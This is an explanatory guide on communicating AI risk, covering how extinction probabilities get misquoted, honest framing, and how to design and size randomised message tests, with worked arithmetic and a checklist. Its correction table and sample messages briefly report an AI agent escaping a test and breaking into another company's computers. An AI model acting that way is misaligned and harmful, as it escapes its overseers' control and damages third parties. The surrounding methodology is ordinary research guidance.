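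The 97 people who read the fifth text, which warned of catastrophe, came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The second result is less certain because the questions about testing differed before and after reading. If confidence in testing did fall, campaigns that warn of catastrophe and then ask for safety tests would need to explain what a test can catch.

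The study looked at a single reading of neutral texts, so it doesn't show what years of headlines about scheming machines might do. It also didn't compare "the agent escaped" with "OpenAI failed to contain the agent". Naming the company is still better when its decisions matter to the story, because it is more informative.

### Giving a probability

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that a figure like a 10% chance of extinction sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim without data behind it. Shendruk's own article also shows how easily such a figure changes when repeated. It quotes Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "within the next decade", then calls it the chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030", about six years earlier. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gives no deadline.

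A speaker who quotes only one expert can also choose almost any estimate of the risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Quoting a survey is better if the speaker says how much the respondents disagree.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, uses the answers of 1,321 AI researchers from 2023 about the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. If five researchers answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%, they would produce the same median and mean, so quoting only the mean makes the typical researcher sound far more worried than they are. The middle 90% of the real answers ran from 0% to 70%. (AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a later round of the survey, from 2024, but Kauk was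 still using the 2023 answers in November 2026.)

Newer surveys cover different questions. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports one in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This is a view on policy and doesn't show how likely they think extinction is.

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 10% if AI progresses rapidly by 2030 and at 2% if it progresses slowly. Quoting the 10% without saying that it assumes rapid progress leaves out a condition that changes the estimate fivefold.

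The same panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, while the public gave 35%. A communicator who wants to tell people something they don't already believe could start with the panel's estimate.

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers, "our survey suggests not". The survey asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most, and most didn't name extinction. But a researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction could still worry more about misinformation.

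Chatbot answers can't replace a survey of people. Kauk asked 241 AI models the 2023 question, and 90% of them gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models had probably learned from human estimates in training, so their answers understate how much people disagree.

### Three sentences and how to correct them

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Experts say there is a 10% chance that AI will kill us all by 2030. | AI researchers disagree widely. In a 2023 survey, at least half put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5% or less, but about one in 20 put it at 70% or more. |
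| AI agents are escaping, and soon nobody will be able to stop them. | In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had got out of a test and broken into another company. Some researchers fear that nobody could stop a far more capable system. |
| Chatbots are driving teenagers to suicide. | Adam Raine's parents say that ChatGPT helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. Nobody knows how common such cases are, but a safety rule could be worth having even if they are rare. |

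The first correction gives the source and the spread. The second puts the event and the prediction in separate sentences, so a listener who doubts the prediction can still accept the event. The third doesn't present one family's allegation as typical.

People tend to generalise from vivid examples even when the speaker doesn't. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), concrete warnings about health information from chatbots lowered trust but didn't make people more confident about when to rely on chatbots. One participant concluded that AI "can not be trusted". A speaker who tells Adam's story should therefore also say what parents can do, or which uses of a chatbot seem less worrying.

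Writers who edit with AI should check that words like "may" and "some" are still in the text. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) found that a cautious text about sweeteners became more assertive after about a hundred rounds of AI rewriting, and that readers rated the rewritten version as more credible than the original. One round would presumably have a smaller effect.

### Opening with jobs when the main worry is extinction

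Suppose a speaker thinks extinction is the greatest danger but opens with jobs, because the audience cares about them. Is that honest?

The case for opening with job losses and raising the speaker's main worry later is that teachers do the same. A physics teacher starts with a falling ball and gets to relativity later, and nobody considers that deceptive. Job losses may also be a real problem in their own right.

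But students know they have signed up for a physics course, whereas people who come to a talk about jobs haven't agreed to a lesson on extinction. The speaker may also want their money or votes. If they later learn that the speaker raised jobs only to lead them to extinction, they may wonder what else the speaker left out. Opponents will be eager to tell them, as Anthropic's critics were when they compared its words with its actions.

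A speaker who cares about jobs mainly as a way to raise other AI risks may also get the facts wrong, because they have less reason to check the figures. The evidence that young people are losing work to AI is still uncertain.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a warning beforehand helped people resist a chatbot that was trying to change their views. An audience might likewise become more guarded when a human speaker openly states their aim, though people may also respect the candour.

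A workable rule is to open only with a harm you would want fixed even if extinction were impossible, and to state your main worry before asking for anything. For example:

> I'm starting with jobs because many of you are worried about them, and so am I. But I worry most that we could lose control of AI altogether. I'll explain why, and then ask you to support a law that requires safety tests.

A 15-second advert has no room for this explanation, so it should go on the page the advert links to, before the button for donating or signing. A speaker who is asked directly about extinction should answer at once, even while still talking about jobs. Under this rule, a parents' group whose members only want safer chatbots doesn't have to mention extinction, because they have no further aim to disclose.

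## Testing a message before using it

Even professionals are bad at guessing which messages will persuade people. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which campaign professionals did no better than members of the public at predicting how well 172 messages on 21 political issues would work. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns had run on 617 of their own ads, with more than 500,000 respondents. Some ads worked better than others, but it was hard to predict which.

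### Setting up the test

A campaign first has to pick one of the five aims (understanding, concern, salience, support for a policy, or action) and one question that measures it. If a useless message has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one question, it has about a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one of ten unrelated questions.

Suppose a campaign wants a law that would pause the most powerful AI systems until outside experts have checked them, and about half the public already agrees. The campaign wants to know whether the military, extinction or everyday-harms framing would raise that support. It has to propose the same law in every message, because otherwise the test would compare policies as well as framings. This puts the military framing at a slight disadvantage, because its usual remedy is a treaty on weapons. A campaign that cares more about the treaty should run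 a separate test that measures support for it.

The next step is to write several messages for each framing, all about equally long and equally calm. Here is one for each:

| Framing | Message |
|---|---|
| Military | An AI agent attacked a computer system that nobody had chosen as its target. Armies are putting AI into their weapons. The law should pause the most powerful systems until outside experts have checked them. |
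| Extinction | An AI agent got out of a test that its own makers had set up. Some scientists fear a stronger one could kill everyone. The law should pause the most powerful systems until outside experts have checked them. |
| Everyday harms | An AI agent broke into another company's computers while it was taking a test. A hospital or a bank could be next. The law should pause the most powerful systems until outside experts have checked them. |

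The test also needs a control group, and the choice of control can change the result. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* describes tests of four messages about COVID-19. All four made people more willing to follow health guidelines than no message did, but none consistently did better than a standard public health message. Together, these comparisons show that giving people a message helped, but that clever wording added little.

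For the AI test, the control group could read an equally long text about something unrelated, so that simply taking part can't explain a difference between the groups. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), for example, the control group chatted with a bot about cats and dogs. A campaign that already has a standard message should test it on another group, since the new message has to do better than the standard one.

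Hou and colleagues included a text about catastrophe to check that a single reading could change views enough for their test to detect. If even a very strong message has no measurable effect, the test may be too insensitive to detect the effects of weaker ones.

A computer should then assign people to groups at random. Before collecting data, the researchers should publish the main question, the comparisons they will make and their rules for excluding people. They should ask the main question straight after the message and again about a month later. They should also give people a chance to take a real action, such as signing a petition.

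The petition matters because a message that changes people's minds may not get them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions. They counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and clicked to sign. In the second of two studies, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points on average. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but the worst of eight for getting signatures.

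The effects on attitudes and on signing were only weakly correlated, at 0.05 across 15 versions of the conversation in the first study and 0.18 across eight in the second. There were too few versions to rule out a moderate correlation, but these results are a good reason to count signatures instead of inferring them from opinions. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had.

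### How many people the test needs

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of the control group that supports the law, and p₂ is the share expected among people who read a message. The value of z₁ depends on how often the researchers are willing to mistake luck for an effect. For the usual 5%, it is 1.96. The value of z₂ depends on the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. For 80% power, it is 0.84.

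To detect a rise from 50% to 55%:

1. Add the two z values and square the result: (1.96 + 0.84)² = 2.80² = 7.84.
2. Work out the variation in people's answers: 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.4975.
3. Square the expected difference: 0.05² = 0.0025.
4. Put these together: 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,560 people per group.

With three framings and a control group, that makes 6,240 people.

But the campaign is comparing three framings with the control, so it has three chances to mistake a random difference for a real effect. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by three and use 1.67% for each comparison. This raises z₁ to 2.394, so the first step gives (2.394 + 0.842)² ≈ 10.47, and the test needs about 2,085 people per group.

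Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed. If half of a 5-point rise has faded by the follow-up, the test has to detect a rise from 50% to 52.5%. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.499375 ÷ 0.000625, or about 6,260 people per group.

| What the test should detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Support rises from 50% to 55% | 1,560 |
| The same, corrected for three comparisons | 2,085 |
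| Support is still 2.5 points higher at follow-up | 6,260 |
| One framing brings support to 55% and another to 57% | 9,650 |
| Petition signing rises from 5% to 7% | 2,210 |

Only the second row includes the correction. The fourth row matters for claims that one framing beats another, because a test can be large enough to show that both framings work and still be much too small to show which is better.

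The follow-up figure of 6,260 people per group counts only those who come back. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, 83.7% of participants returned after a week. At that rate, a campaign would have to recruit about 7,480 people per group, and more are likely to drop out over a month.

Few campaigns can afford this. One way to save money is to test a single framing against a control, which takes 3,120 people to detect a 5-point effect. Another is to ask the main question before the message as well as after it. If the two answers correlate at 0.64, as some did in the Annenberg survey waves, the test needs about 40% fewer people, because the researchers can account for what each person already thought. But some people will stick to their first answer to look consistent.

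### Why each framing needs several messages

If a campaign tests one message about extinction against one about everyday harms and the second does better, everyday harms may be the better framing, or that message may just be better written. Testing more people can't settle which, because they would all read the same two messages.

Election ads give some idea of how large the problem could be. According to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, the true effects of different ads on vote choice had a standard deviation (a measure of how much they differ) of 0.3 to 1.4 points, depending on the election. That standard deviation was about half the average effect.

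If AI messages vary in the same proportion, the effects of messages that use a framing with an average effect of 5 points would have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If a campaign compared two framings that are equally good on average, using one message for each, the choice of messages alone would give the difference between them a standard deviation of 2.5 × √2, or about 3.5 points. With five messages for each framing, that standard deviation would fall to 2.5 × √(2/5), or about 1.6 points.

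The sample-size formula ignores variation between messages that share a framing. With 1,560 people per group and five messages per framing, the power to draw a conclusion about the framing in general is about 66% rather than 80%. With ten messages per framing, it is about 73%, and the only extra work is writing the additional messages.

Hoes and Gilardi used five headlines per framing. The MaxDiff test used three messages per theme, and one bad line lowered the whole theme's score. Researchers should publish the result for each message. If four messages about extinction have no effect and the fifth raises support by 20 points, the campaign has found a good message but hasn't shown that extinction is a good framing.

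### How quickly the effect fades

Most tests of AI messages measure opinion within minutes. Studies that went back to people later found that much of the effect had gone.

| Study | Time until follow-up | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | 1 week | Less than half of the effect |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 1 month | 36–42% |
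| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI persuaders | 5–10 months | 14% |
| The same, human persuaders | 5–10 months | 5%, which could be chance |

The first study had Democrats chat for five minutes with a bot about how Republicans think, and measured how warmly they felt towards Republicans. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot for about nine minutes on average. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders. The chatbots changed opinions by 12.9 points immediately and 1.9 points at the follow-up. In a separate study, chatbots persuaded people to give more to charity but had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

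None of these conversations was a warning about AI, and the effect of a few sentences might fade at a different rate. Still, assuming that half the effect survives a month looks slightly optimistic. If only 14% of a 5-point rise survived, the test would have to detect a difference of 0.7 points, which would require about 80,000 people per group. A follow-up after a month makes more sense than one after a year.

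People are easier to persuade to sign a petition or make a phone call while a message's effect is fresh. A campaign that needs votes in six months will probably have to repeat its message, but repetition may not work. In the experiment described in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot that covertly argued for a position over eight weeks moved opinion only about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation inside a survey. The survey measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, so the comparison also shows how much an immediate measurement can overstate a lasting effect.

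### Letters from the future

A message can move people emotionally without changing what they support. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with American parents. The control group read a formal report describing two versions of 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. A second group read the same content as an AI-written letter from someone living in 2050. A third read a letter that seemed to come from their own child and drew on details such as the child's name and age.

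The researchers then asked about a package of climate policies and offered a 50-cent bonus that people could keep or give to a tree-planting charity. The table shows how the letters changed the average answer compared with the report. The brackets contain the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

| Outcome | Letter from a stranger | Letter from own child |
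|---|---|---|
| Empathy with people in 2050 | +0.63 (0.47 to 0.79) | +0.54 (0.37 to 0.71) |
| Support for the policies, from 1 to 7 | −0.01 (−0.20 to 0.18) | −0.05 (−0.25 to 0.14) |
| Share who donated | +3 points (−2 to 9) | +4 points (−2 to 10) |

The letters raised empathy by 0.63 points but didn't detectably change support for the policies. Anyone who had measured only empathy would have called the letters a success, and might have predicted that support would rise by about 0.33, because people with one point more empathy supported the policies by about half a point more (0.52). A rise of 0.33 is well outside the range that fits the data. Empathetic people may support climate policy for other reasons, or the letters may have had a second effect that cancelled the first. The letters also made the better future seem less likely, which would fit the second explanation, but the researchers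 hadn't planned that analysis in advance.

The result for donations is much less clear. The data are consistent with anything from a small fall in donations to a rise of 9 or 10 points, which would be valuable to a charity. With this many people, the study could reliably detect only a rise of about 8 points or more. It found no detectable effect on donations, but this doesn't show that the letters fail to increase giving.

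The choice of whom to analyse may also have skewed the results. The researchers recruited 3,000 people and kept the 2,422 who passed their checks. They analysed only the 1,654 who had clicked through both versions of the future, which left 659 in the control group, 515 who read the stranger's letter and 480 who read the child's. If the 2,422 had been split evenly, about 82% of the control group but only 59% of the child-letter group would have been analysed. Parents who finish a letter from an imaginary child may be more patient than those who give up, or care more about the climate, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. The researchers had registered the exclusion rule beforehand, but that doesn't fix the problem. It is safer to analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they finished reading.

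### Testing with the other side in the room

A message that works in a survey may fail once an opponent replies. In an experiment reported in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman had people read arguments about a plan to limit a city's growth, either from one side or from both. A strong argument for the plan might be that it would protect open space, and a strong argument against it might be that it would raise housing costs. Strong arguments moved opinion when people read only one side, but strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel out. Repeating a weak argument didn't make up for its weakness, and a weak argument could even push people the other way when they also read a strong one against it.

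The obvious opposing argument on AI is the race argument, that China will overtake the United States if American companies pause. To include it, the campaign can split each of its four groups in two and show one half a text making that argument. The text should be as persuasive as one a real opponent would use, so it is best to copy an opponent's text or ask an opponent to write one.

The results might look like this (the numbers are made up):

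| Message | Support without the race argument | Support with it |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 50% | 44% |
| Extinction | 58% | 46% |
| Everyday harms | 55% | 51% |

Without the race argument, extinction looks like the better framing, because it raises support 8 points above the control group's, compared with 5 for everyday harms. With the race argument, the gains are 2 points for extinction and 7 for everyday harms. In that case, the campaign should choose everyday harms, or add a reply about China to the extinction message and test it again.

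Eight groups of 1,560 would take 12,480 people. A campaign that can afford only half that many should probably show the race argument to every participant, since the real audience will hear it. But if every framing fails, the campaign won't know whether its messages were weak or the race argument was strong.

The order of the messages also matters. In a 2010 study, Chong and Druckman found that when opposing messages arrived at different times, people tended to give more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. So half the participants should read the race argument first and half should read it last. A more ambitious test would be to send the race argument a week later.

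### How a test can mislead

| Problem | Sign of it |
|---|---|
| People predict that they will act, but don't | The results say "would sign" or "more likely to contact", with no count of signatures or calls |
| The sample comes from an opt-in panel | People signed up to take surveys for pay, and "representative" only means that their age, sex and so on match the public's |
| Concern rises but support doesn't | The headline is about worry or empathy, and the policy question is missing or appears only in an appendix |
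| The average hides a backlash | There are no separate results for each party |
| The winner was lucky | One message out of many did well, once |

Opt-in panels are less of a problem for experiments than for polls. An experiment can still work if panel members hold different opinions from the public, which would bias a poll, as long as they react to the message in a similar way. In 2018 Alexander Coppock and colleagues examined 27 pairs of experiments, each run once on a national sample and once on a convenience sample, and found broadly similar effects. But panel members are paid to read the whole message, unlike people who come across it in an ad.

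An average can hide a backlash. If a message raises support by 12 points among Democrats and lowers it by 8 among Republicans, and the sample contains equal numbers of each, average support rises by 2 points, which makes a divisive message look weak. Detecting a gap this wide takes few extra people, but detecting a 5-point difference between the parties' reactions takes about four times as many people as detecting a 5-point effect overall. A small study that finds no difference between the parties is therefore weak evidence that they react alike.

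When researchers test many messages, some often come out ahead by chance. One COVID-19 message appeared to beat the standard message in one study, but did not when the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later under nearly the same conditions. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that people can think more highly of a message without changing their attitudes, so ratings can't replace repeating the test.

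When Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbots with human persuaders, they found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive and that people largely could not tell them apart. Somebody therefore has to check the facts in a message before it is tested.

### A checklist for claims that a framing "works"

If the answer to question 2 or 3 is bad, the study can't show that the message caused anything. The other questions are about how much to trust the result and where it applies.

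1. **What changed?** Worry, support for a law and signatures are different results.
2. **Compared with what?** A before-and-after survey with no control group, like the one at the Harvard event, isn't enough.
3. **Did chance decide who saw which message, and did the analysis keep everyone?** Look for groups that shrank by different amounts.
4. **How many messages represented each framing?** If there was only one, the result is about that message.
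5. **Who wrote them?** People who prefer one framing may write it better.
6. **Did the researchers publish their plan first?** Check that the headline result is the one they planned to measure.
7. **How large is the effect, and how uncertain?** A range from −2 to 10 points doesn't mean "no effect".
8. **Did anyone ask again later?** Check how many people came back.
9. **Did anybody do anything?** Count signatures, donations or calls, but not intentions.
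10. **Did people also hear the other side?** For any message that asks for restraint, that means the race argument.
11. **Who took part, and did any group move the other way?** Look for results by party.
12. **Has anyone repeated it?** A second study by people who expected a different result is worth most.
13. **Is the message true?** The experiment can't answer this one.
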